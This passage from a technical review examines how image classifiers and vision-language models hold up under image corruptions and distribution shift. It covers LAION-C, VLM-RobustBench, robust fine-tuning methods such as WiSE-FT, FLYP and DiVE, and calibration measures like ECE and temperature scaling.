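Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers, though people were far ahead a few years earlier. The averages support this, but the models' lead comes entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers distortions. On the other three distortions, the best human observer averaged 64% and EVA-02 averaged 63%.

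The comparison also favours the models in some ways. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the best person on each distortion was chosen from about six people, while the best model was chosen from dozens. The photographs came from ImageNet, and every vision model in the table was trained on ImageNet's labels. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison in that respect, and it scored about the same as the best person and 7 points above the average person.

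The two leading models are EVA models, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images before they were fine-tuned on labels. Li and colleagues suggest that this training might help with covered objects, in which case shapes and stickers would be less new to EVA than to CLIP. The evidence is mixed, though, because BEiT-v2, which was trained in a similar way, scored only 12% on shapes. The scores for these two distortions also need some caution. For CLIP ViT-H, the paper's main results give 64.4% on shapes and 24.6% on stickers, but its breakdown by intensity averages about 12% and 45%.

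Li and colleagues point out that models may also succeed on covered objects by using the background. This helps when stickers hide the object, but the same habit causes errors when an animal appears in an unusual setting. Models and people agreed only weakly on which images they got wrong, which fits this explanation. Their agreement was about 0.15 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o had a different problem, and tended to name something shown on the stickers instead of the object behind them.

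None of the vision models tested on LAION-C was a zero-shot CLIP model, so the results are evidence about large encoders after fine-tuning. They confirm that these encoders are much more accurate than a ResNet-50 on distortions that neither is likely to have seen in training. If Li and colleagues are right about how rare these distortions are on the web, the CLIP encoders' 37-point advantage can't come from training on web images that contain them. It could still come from the encoders' much greater size as well as from their training data.

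It is unknown whether LAION-C predicts failures in use. Li and colleagues describe it as a proxy for unforeseen conditions, but they don't compare its scores with the accuracy of deployed systems. Its model rankings partly agree with those from ImageNet-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both tests.

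### Generative models under 133 kinds of damage

Since a generative model can answer some questions without the image, its loss of accuracy is hard to interpret. If corruption costs it 5 points, that may be a small part of what the image contributed or nearly all of it. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, deal with this by also testing each model with the image removed:

```
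visual gain = accuracy on clean images − accuracy without images

relative corruption error = (loss of accuracy from corruption / visual gain) × 100%
```

Relative corruption error is 0% if the corruption does no harm, and 100% if the model does only as well as it would without the image.

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They applied 42 corruptions at three strengths each, plus seven on-off changes such as mirroring, for a total of 133 settings. Two of the models were reasoning versions, which they report separately. The table covers the other nine on 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of image understanding.

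| Model | Clean images (%) | No image (%) | Largest loss (points) | Largest loss as share of visual gain (%) | Mean relative corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 40.2 | 26.3 | 55 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 42.0 | 30.2 | 63 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 43.0 | 29.4 | 62 | 3.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 41.4 | 30.5 | 68 | 7.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 38.3 | 31.7 | 62 | 6.5 |
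| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 42.1 | 29.4 | 66 | 6.0 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 44.9 | 33.1 | 76 | 5.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 40.0 | 33.9 | 70 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.3 | 41.2 | 32.1 | 73 | 6.4 |

Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, scores 88.4% with clean images and 40.2% without images, so its visual gain is 48.2 points. In the worst of the 133 settings, corruption lowers its score by 26.3 points, or 55% of the visual gain. The average loss across all settings is only about 2 points, or 3.9% of the gain.

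Most of the corruptions barely reduce accuracy, but a few reduce it sharply. Strong JPEG compression lowers accuracy by 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models, as one would expect if training on web data prepares models for common kinds of damage. The largest drops, of up to 34 points, come from a resampling operation called "upsample". Strong elastic stretching lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest that such changes disturb a vision transformer's image patches, whereas darkening or compression leaves the spatial layout intact, but they didn't test this directly.

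It is also unclear whether the upsampling result reflects a weakness in the models. At its strongest, the operation has a scale factor of 6. Enlarging the picture would not by itself lose any detail, and shrinking it again would nearly undo the change. But all nine models lose at least 26 points, which suggests that the operation also removes part of the image, perhaps by cropping the enlarged picture to its original size. If so, no model could avoid some of the loss.

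How damaged an image looked was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. Glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels as frosted glass does, lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points at its mildest setting, while reducing brightness to a tenth lowered it by 1.6 points. A separate table gives a loss of 4.0 points from this darkening for the Qwen models alone. That is still less than the loss from glass blur, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that darkening turned only about 3% of the Qwen models' answers from right to wrong.

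However, the mildest glass blur may not be mild. For the Qwen models, the accuracy loss shrank from 7.0 points at the lowest strength to 4.1 at the highest. The listed strengths differ only in the amount of blurring. If the scrambling stays the same, more blurring would smooth over the scrambled pixels and make the picture easier to read.

Some of the on-off changes can also change the correct answer, but the answer key stayed the same. Mirroring an image changes the answer to a question about which object is on the left, and inverting the colours changes the answer to one about the colour of a car. Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues count all of these losses as failures, although some of the answers marked wrong may correctly describe the altered image.

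### Questions that barely need the image

On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each, the average visual gain was only 11.9 points, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Relative corruption error becomes unstable when the visual gain is this small. Qwen3-VL-4B had a visual gain of 7.1 points, and its largest loss from a corruption was 7.4, a relative corruption error of 104%. Saxena and colleagues call such a corruption "truly adversarial" because the model would have done better with no image. But with 532 questions, the 0.3-point difference is about two questions. The same model's mean relative corruption error was −6.8%, meaning that corruption raised accuracy by about half a point on average, which is also too small to mean much.

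Reasoning raised accuracy on these questions but did not protect against the worst corruptions. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% on clean images and lost up to 23.1 points, while the ordinary version scored 35.2% and lost up to 9.0. At worst, both scored about 26 or 27%. Both 4B versions fell to about 24%. The reasoning versions lost more because they extracted more information from clean images, and the worst corruptions removed nearly all of it.

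Saxena and colleagues also computed mCE on MMBench, with Gemma 3 as the reference. Qwen3-VL-30B had the best score, 62.9%, but its error rate on clean images was already 63% of Gemma's (9.3% against 14.7%), so the score reflects its general accuracy rather than robustness to corruption. Absolute losses are more useful for identifying the most harmful corruptions. Under strong shot noise, which imitates a sensor in low light, Gemma lost 12.9 points and the InternVL models 12.4, while the Qwen models lost 5.1.

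These results apply to open models. The closed models that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so neither benchmark covers the frontier models on sale in 2026. Anyone using one of those can run the same kind of test by corrupting a few hundred of their own images. The resizing and cropping applied before the model receives an image are a sensible place to start, because an operator can fix them more easily than the effects of weather. A model may also stay confident when corruption makes it wrong, which accuracy does not measure.

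### Segmentation models

A segmentation model marks which pixels belong to each object, and none of the four benchmarks above tests this. Their results may not carry over to segmentation, because a model can name an object correctly and still get its outline wrong. The usual score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover together. If blur makes a model draw every outline one pixel too wide on each side, an object 200 pixels square still scores 98%, but one 20 pixels square scores 83%. Geometric corruptions such as stretching also move the true outline, so the tester has to change the annotation in the same way. In a system that removes backgrounds before classification, as in Rubinstein and colleagues' experiments, a corruption that the classifier could handle may still cause an error if the segmentation model cuts away part of the object.

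## Fine-tuning without losing robustness

Fine-tuning a zero-shot model on labelled images for a task usually improves its accuracy, but the improvement may not extend to images from other conditions. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned one of OpenAI's largest CLIP models on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on five shifted test sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely copies ImageNet, and fell on the other four.

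Testing a fine-tuned model on more ImageNet photographs doesn't reveal how much robustness it has lost. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model at two learning rates, one ten times the other, ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who picks the settings that score best on the target data could end up with a much less robust model without noticing.

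### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, trace the loss of robustness to the output layer. Fine-tuning commonly starts by attaching a randomly initialized output layer to the pretrained encoder. The first predictions are badly wrong, and these large errors change the encoder before the output layer has learned to use the existing features.

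Their argument uses a network with only two linear layers. The encoder B turns an input x into features Bx, and the output layer v turns the features into a prediction. For squared error, the gradient for the encoder from one training example is

```
prediction = vᵀBx

∂(vᵀBx − y)² / ∂B = 2 · (vᵀBx − y) · v · xᵀ
```

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is large at first. The factor xᵀ restricts the change to directions that the training inputs cover. If an input u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and its features Bu never change. By the end of training, the output layer v fits the altered features of the training data, but the network also applies it to the unaltered features of unfamiliar inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

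As a toy example, suppose the correct output is always x₁ + x₂, but every training input has x₂ = 0. The pretrained encoder computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the ideal output weight is v = 1. Training v alone finds this value, which makes the network correct for every input.

Now suppose v starts at 0 and training adjusts v and the encoder together in very small steps. Training stops when b₁ reaches 1.27 and v reaches 0.79, because their product is then 1 and the training error is zero. But b₂ is still 1, so the network multiplies x₂ by 0.79 instead of 1. If v had started at 2, the network would multiply x₂ by 1.82. Neither mistake can be detected from the training data.

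In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' single-layer model, the weights in unseen directions also stayed the same, which preserved what the model had learned in pretraining. In a two-layer model, leaving those weights unchanged can do harm because the old features no longer match the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, if the pretrained features are good and the test inputs vary in directions absent from the training data, fine-tuning from a random output layer leaves some error under shift throughout training, so stopping early can't remove it. The proof covers only two-layer linear networks, but experiments with deep networks gave similar results. Even when the researchers used the shifted test data to decide when to stop, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy under shift, compared with 67.1% for training only the output layer.

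### Training the output layer first

The remedy is to train the output layer with the encoder frozen, then fine-tune the whole network. In the example above, v reaches 1 in the first stage, so no error remains to change the encoder in the second. Real features never fit a task perfectly, so the encoder still changes, but Kumar and colleagues measured changes 10 to 100 times smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning.

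They fine-tuned CLIP and other pretrained encoders on six datasets and tested them on ten distribution shifts, including four ImageNet variants, satellite images from other continents, and photographs for models trained on sketches.

| What training adjusts | Target data (%) | Shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network from the start | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

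Fine-tuning the whole network from the start beat training only the output layer on just two of the ten shifted test sets, ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which both closely replicate the original data. The theory predicts this exception because images very similar to the training data mostly lie in directions that training covered.

A random output layer can't be the whole explanation, however. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, whose output weights are the text vectors for the class names, and their model still lost accuracy under shift. The theory can partly account for this, because the zero-shot classifier also fits ImageNet imperfectly at first, so its errors still change the encoder. But when they froze the encoder and trained only the output layer, average accuracy under shift also fell, from 73.4% to 72.6%. Training can't distort frozen features,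 so this drop must come from the output layer, which may have learned misleading cues from ImageNet.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues' own method, WiSE-FT, repairs the model after ordinary fine-tuning. It takes a weighted average of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, weight by weight:

```
w = (1 − a) · w_zero-shot + a · w_fine-tuned
```

With a = 0 this is the zero-shot model, and with a = 1 it is the fine-tuned one.

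| Test set | a = 0 (%) | a = 0.5 (%) | a = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 76.9 | 68.6 |

The averaged model beats both other models on every test set, including ImageNet. It is also a single network of the same size, so running it takes no more compute.

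This result is surprising because averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts gives a network that does no better than guessing. Here, one model started as a copy of the other, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. Researchers had already seen this in networks that share part of their training, but Wortsman and colleagues leave the reason open.

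The benefit is easier to understand when only the output layer has changed, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' class scores. The gap between the top two scores was larger for the zero-shot model on most of the shifted sets, and larger for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. A larger gap has more effect on the average, so the average tends to follow the model that handles the image better. For example, if the zero-shot model puts the right class for a sketch 5 points ahead of a wrong one, and the fine-tuned model puts the wrong class 2 points ahead, the average puts the right class 1.5 points ahead.

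### Choosing the mixture without shifted data

Wortsman and colleagues recommend a = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. Choosing the best a using the shifted test sets would have raised average accuracy on them only from 76.9% to 77.4%. But 0.5 isn't always the best compromise. For a ViT-H model pretrained on labelled images, they report that a = 0.8 improved accuracy under shift by 2.2 points over the fine-tuned model and kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points.

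A developer can also choose a by comparing values on held-out target images, which requires no further training. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) did this with a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16. Picking the a with the highest accuracy on ImageNet validation images raised average accuracy under shift from 54.8% to 61.3%.

This works when mixing in the zero-shot model also improves accuracy on the target data, as it does on ImageNet. When it doesn't, the procedure will choose the fine-tuned model unchanged. Someone who expects a shift may then prefer the lowest a that keeps target accuracy within, say, half a point of the best, assuming that keeping more of the original model preserves more robustness.

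### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

Goyal and colleagues propose a different change, FLYP, which keeps CLIP's contrastive loss during fine-tuning. Each training image gets a caption made from its label, such as "a photo of a dog", and training continues as if these were ordinary image-text pairs. FLYP updates both the image and text encoders, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually updates only the image encoder and the output layer. The fine-tuned model classifies images by comparing them with class texts, as in zero-shot classification.

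The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/16. The last two columns give results after averaging each model's weights with the zero-shot model's, using a mixing coefficient a chosen on ImageNet validation images.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Five shifts (%) | ImageNet, averaged weights (%) | Five shifts, averaged weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | – | – |
| Output layer only | 79.9 | 57.2 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
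| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| Output layer first | 81.8 | 60.5 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.2 |

FLYP and training the output layer first are about equally accurate under shift without averaging, but FLYP leads by 1.4 points when both use it. Averaging matters more than the choice between these two methods. Ordinary fine-tuning is the worst method under shift without averaging, but with averaging it beats the unaveraged versions of both.

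Nobody has a good explanation for FLYP's advantage. The contrastive loss has an apparent flaw, because if a batch contains two photographs of dogs, it treats the caption of one as a wrong match for the other. But when Goyal and colleagues removed these false mismatches on a two-class task with tissue images, accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Replacing the contrastive loss with an ordinary classification loss, while still training both encoders, also made the model worse, as did freezing the text encoder. Using one caption template instead of 80 made no difference. They conclude that matching the pretraining procedure exactly helps, but this doesn't explain why.

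### Prompt learning and low-rank adapters

If changing the encoder causes much of the damage, changing less of it seems safer. Prompt learning leaves both encoders frozen. In its basic version, it replaces the words before each class name, such as "a photo of a", with a few vectors, and training adjusts only those vectors. Sixteen vectors of 512 numbers each, for example, would give 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with many millions in the encoders.

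Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, write that prompt learning "perfectly maintains the generalization ability", but that its few trainable parameters often limit accuracy on the target task. The first claim is true in the sense that deleting the learned prompt restores the original model. With the prompt in place, the model may be less robust than before, because the prompt determines the class vectors and can fit quirks of the target data just as a trained output layer can. When Wortsman and colleagues trained an output layer on a frozen encoder, it still lost a little accuracy under shift.

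Low-rank adapters (LoRA) do alter the encoder, but only in a restricted way. The original weight matrix W₀ stays frozen, and training learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

```
W = W₀ + B·A        B has r columns, A has r rows
```

For a 768 × 768 matrix and r = 8, training adjusts 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the matrix's 589,824. This saves memory, and *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) argues that it also keeps the model close to its pretrained state.

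However, the restriction applies only to the rank of the change, and a low-rank change can still be large and can still distort features. In Kumar and colleagues' two-layer network, the gradient for the encoder is v times a row vector, so every step of ordinary fine-tuning is a rank-one change.

Chopra and colleagues' results give no sign that adapters protect robustness. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and computed an average that gives equal weight to three ImageNet shifts and to eight other classification datasets. Zero-shot CLIP scored 57.4%, full fine-tuning 56.6% and LoRA 55.0%. LoRA was also 2 points less accurate than full fine-tuning on ImageNet itself. These results cover only one model and one adapter configuration, so adapters may do better elsewhere. Still, a developer who uses them to save memory should test for lost robustness.

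### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods let the encoder change but add a penalty for the kinds of change that their designers consider harmful. Suzuki and colleagues' method, DiVE, tries to preserve the distances between the model's feature vectors. It adds two penalties to FLYP's loss, which it computes on a separate set of captioned images:

```
u = image vector after fine-tuning − image vector before
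v = text vector after fine-tuning − text vector before

penalty = average of |u − m|² + |v − m|² + |u − v|²
```

Here m is a running average of all these differences. If every vector moves by the same amount in the same direction, the penalty is zero and the distances between vectors stay the same. The model can therefore still adapt, whereas an older method, SnD, penalises any movement of the image vectors.

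After fine-tuning on ImageNet, DiVE averaged 63.2% accuracy on the five usual distribution shifts, against 59.5% for Suzuki and colleagues' own run of FLYP and 60.7% for SnD. The gain over FLYP may not justify the extra training, because Goyal and colleagues had already reached 63.2% by averaging FLYP's weights with the zero-shot model's. DiVE also needs extra captioned images, and its average fell to 60.6% when it had 8,000 of them instead of 3 million.

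DiVE has a clearer advantage over FLYP when the model needs to keep its other abilities. On ten datasets unrelated to the fine-tuning, zero-shot CLIP averaged 66.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced this to 35.7% and FLYP to 49.5%, while DiVE kept 63.7%. On flower species, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 71% to 16%. This loss varies a lot between experiments, though. On Chopra and colleagues' eight datasets, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2 points, and WiSE-FT did slightly better than the original model.

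Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, penalise changes in the model's outputs instead of its features or weights. Their method, function-space regularisation, creates distorted copies of the training images to stand in for shifted ones. One penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's outputs on these copies close to the original model's, and another keeps its predictions for each copy close to those for the undistorted image:

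```
loss = classification loss
     + λ₁ · average of |f(x̃) − f₀(x̃)|²
     + λ₂ · average of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x̃) )
```

Here f₀ is the original model, f is the fine-tuned one, x̃ is the distorted copy of image x, and KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. With ViT-B/16, the method averaged 63.0% on ImageNet variants, compared with 56.3% for FLYP and 59.4% for the zero-shot model. It also beat the zero-shot model with two other CLIP encoders. One was a ResNet-50, for which no competing fine-tuning method beat the zero-shot model. Yuan and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include WiSE-FT. Their 3.6-point gain over the zero-shot model is slightly smaller than the 4.5-point gain Goyal and colleagues got by combining FLYP with weight averaging, although the test sets and training settings may differ.

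Chopra and colleagues' method, GRACE, mainly addresses adversarial examples. It trains low-rank adapters while searching for small changes to the adapted weights that would most increase the loss, so that the final model tolerates such changes. A further penalty compares three feature vectors for each image: one from the original image, one from an adversarially altered copy, and one from the model with altered weights. The penalty is the volume of the box the three vectors span, which shrinks to zero as they come together.

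| Method (CLIP ViT-B/32) | ImageNet (%) | Three natural shifts (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Three shifts under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4 | 55.6 | 32.7 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9 | 56.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2 | 56.1 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| FLYP | 72.2 | 56.3 | 30.1 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 74.2 | 54.4 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

On unaltered images, GRACE is less accurate under shift than WiSE-FT or FLYP, and it loses over 12 points on ImageNet-A compared with the zero-shot model. The paper's headline figure of 57.0% under shift also includes the eight unrelated datasets, on which GRACE did better. GRACE is worth considering if someone might deliberately alter the images, since the other methods in the table have no resistance to this. For ordinary changes of camera or setting, these results favour the simpler methods.

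### Wildlife cameras and satellite images

Most of these comparisons use ImageNet variants, and CLIP's pretraining data probably included many similar images, especially drawings. High accuracy on ImageNet-R after fine-tuning therefore mostly shows that the model kept what it had already learned about drawings. It is weaker evidence of how well the model handles conditions that neither pretraining nor fine-tuning covered.

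Two datasets from the WILDS collection are closer to ordinary use. iWildCam contains photographs of 182 classes of animal from automatic cameras, and its shifted test uses cameras absent from training. Its score is F1, which combines the share of a species' animals that the model finds with how often the model is right when it names that species. The average counts every species equally. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of land and buildings. Its shifted test uses images from later years, and the score is accuracy in the region of the world where the model is least accurate. All the models in the table use a ViT-B/16 encoder.

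| Method | iWildCam, familiar cameras (F1) | iWildCam, new cameras (F1) | FMoW, unshifted (%) | FMoW, worst region under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Output layer only | 44.5 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| Output layer first | 49.7 | 34.7 | 68.4 | 40.4 |
| FLYP | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |
| FLYP, averaged weights | 52.5 | 37.1 | not given | not given |
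| DiVE | 53.1 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 42.3 |

On these images, ordinary fine-tuning greatly improves accuracy under shift, tripling the score on new cameras and doubling accuracy in the worst region. The loss of robustness seen on ImageNet depends on a zero-shot model that already does well under shift, and CLIP does badly here. Its low scores may partly reflect unfamiliar class names, but its features also seem less suited to these tasks. Training only the output layer is worse under shift than training the whole network, the reverse of what Kumar and colleagues usually found. This is consistent with their theory, which assumes good pretrained features. In their FMoW experiment, training only the output layer did better under shift (36.6% versus 32.0%), but they used a ResNet-50 and trained it only on images from North America.

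The differences between the methods are also smaller than on ImageNet. DiVE beats ordinary fine-tuning by about 2 points on new cameras and 3 in the worst region, and FLYP's score on new cameras has a margin of error of 1.2 points. Yuan and colleagues report a higher score of 39.3 on new cameras. That is 17 points above the 22.1 their paper gives for FLYP, but less than 4 above the 35.6 that Goyal and colleagues measured for it. Using a larger encoder with higher-resolution images helped more than any of these methods, raising FLYP with averaged weights from 37.1 to 46.0.

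The two groups that tested weight averaging on these datasets got different results. Wortsman and colleagues found that a = 0.5 improved ordinary fine-tuning under shift by 6.2 points on iWildCam and 3.5 on FMoW, with almost no loss on unshifted images. Goyal and colleagues found that averaging did not improve ordinary fine-tuning on either dataset, although it raised FLYP's score on new cameras by 1.5 points. Wortsman and colleagues used a larger model, but the difference may also arise because Goyal and colleagues chose a using images from familiar conditions. In Goyal and colleagues' iWildCam results, ordinary fine-tuning scored the same with and without averaging, as it would if they had chosen a = 1.

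A developer can avoid this problem by leaving a few cameras or regions out of the training data and choosing the model that performs best on them. This favors models that work well in new locations, and it needs no images from the eventual deployment. The choice will be most reliable if the left-out locations differ from the rest about as much as the future ones will.

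## Calibration: whether confidence matches accuracy

Testing a model at left-out locations shows how often it is likely to be wrong in a new place, but users need its confidence to judge which answers to doubt. A wildlife survey might accept every label to which the model assigns at least 95% confidence and send the other photographs to a biologist. This rule is safe only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For a perfectly calibrated model, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

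Researchers usually summarise miscalibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort n predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

```
ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · | accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m |
```

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 51 are right (85%), and 40 with 65% confidence, of which 28 are right (70%). The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and both gaps add to the ECE. But opposite errors within a bin cancel, so the result depends somewhat on how researchers draw the bins.

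### Why a low ECE is not enough

If the survey's model is right on 90% of photographs and assigns 90% confidence to every one, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong labels. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right labels from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and a constant confidence scores 0.5.

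Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, measured a case close to this extreme in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small generative model. When a prompt asked the model to state its confidence as a number, the stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.56. The probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers had a worse ECE, 0.053, and an AUROC of 0.95. Selecting the measure with the lower ECE would therefore favor stated confidence, which is nearly useless for catching errors.

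AUROC has the opposite weakness. It stays the same if every confidence is halved, even though the survey's 95% rule would then reject everything. A user who makes decisions based on confidence values needs both measures.

### Temperature scaling

Confidence that is consistently too high or too low is easy to correct. Temperature scaling divides every class score z by one number T before the softmax:

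```
p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

The developer chooses the temperature T that minimizes the average of −log p on a labelled calibration set, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a T below 1 raises it, without changing accuracy.

CLIP already has a temperature from its training, and temperature scaling adjusts it. In the earlier example with scores of 28, 25 and 20, dividing the scores by T = 2 lowers CLIP's confidence in the best match from 95% to 81%. A single temperature can't help much if the model is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others.

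### Zero-shot CLIP before and after scaling

Minderer and colleagues (2021) reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that zero-shot CLIP models were well calibrated for their accuracy. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, point out that this observation came mainly from models trained on OpenAI's data. They compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers and found that CLIP was not consistently better calibrated. CLIP models trained on 80 million LAION image-text pairs were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet-trained networks.

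*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, widened the comparison to 84 zero-shot models. The table gives some of its results. Accuracy and ECE are averages over ImageNet and six related test sets, and the temperature was fitted on half of ImageNet's validation images. The figures for OpenAI's data, SigLIP and ViTamin come from a separate comparison that appears to use the same tests.

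| Model | Training data | Accuracy (%) | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 59 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 61 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 64 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | MetaCLIP-400M (filtered) | 67 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B (filtered) | 70 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | CommonPool-L (unfiltered) | 43 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
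| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 68 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| ViTamin-L | not given | 79 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The OpenAI and LAION-400M models have the same encoder design, similar accuracy and about as many training pairs. The LAION model's ECE is twice the OpenAI model's before scaling and slightly smaller afterwards. In this pair, the difference in training data seems to have mainly affected the overall level of confidence, which one number can correct.

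The more accurate models in this table are not consistently better calibrated. The CommonPool model is the least accurate but has one of the lowest calibration errors before temperature scaling. ViTamin, a CLIP-style model with a different image encoder, is the most accurate but has by far the highest calibration error, which temperature scaling barely reduces. Filtering the training data raised accuracy but did little to improve calibration. SigLIP's calibration error is close to CLIP's before scaling and slightly lower after it, although Tu and colleagues' summary lists SigLIP as weak on calibration.

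With those exceptions, CLIP still compares well on calibration after temperature scaling has removed differences in overall confidence. Tu and colleagues found that, among models of similar accuracy, scaled zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than scaled ImageNet classifiers on both ImageNet and the shifted test sets. On ImageNet-A, a temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet images reduced CLIP's calibration error but did not clearly improve the other models' calibration.

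### Using a temperature on other data

Labelled images from the setting where a model will be used are often scarce, so it matters whether a temperature fitted on other images still works. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) covers 35 models, mostly variants of CLIP. Each temperature was fitted on ImageNet photographs and tested on other ImageNet photographs, renditions and sketches. Temperature scaling lowered the vision-language models' average ECE to 0.05 but raised the average for ImageNet-trained models to 0.15.

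A likely reason is that the temperature matches confidence to accuracy on ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-trained networks lose far more accuracy on drawings than CLIP does. Much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings comes from drawings in its training data, which may also explain why the temperature transfers. If so, the temperature might not transfer to kinds of images that the web data lacked.

The classes used to fit the temperature can also differ from the test classes. Temperatures fitted on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, or on DomainNet's photographs greatly reduced ECE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Fitting on coarse classes such as "bag" and testing on finer ones such as "backpack" worked nearly as well as fitting on the finer classes, and so did the reverse. Prompt wording hardly mattered either, since a temperature fitted with one template worked with other templates and with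 descriptions written by a language model.

The researchers also used the Fréchet inception distance to measure how much the calibration and test images differed. This distance only weakly predicted the remaining calibration error, and similarity between the label sets also mattered. A calibration set that looks similar to the deployment images is therefore not always the best choice.

ECE stopped improving after 40 to 50 calibration images, even on tasks with 345 or 1,000 classes, where most classes had no example in the set. This makes sense because temperature scaling estimates only one number. The result is an average over ten random draws, though, and a developer gets only one. Fifty images are also too few to check whether calibration worked. If the model gets about 70% of them right, the margin of error on its accuracy is about 13 points either way, larger than most of the calibration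 errors in the table above.

More flexible methods lacked some of these advantages. Vector scaling fits separate parameters for each class, so it needed about 5,000 images and can't transfer to other classes. Spline fitting, which learns a smooth curve that maps raw confidence to corrected confidence, transferred about as well as temperature scaling.

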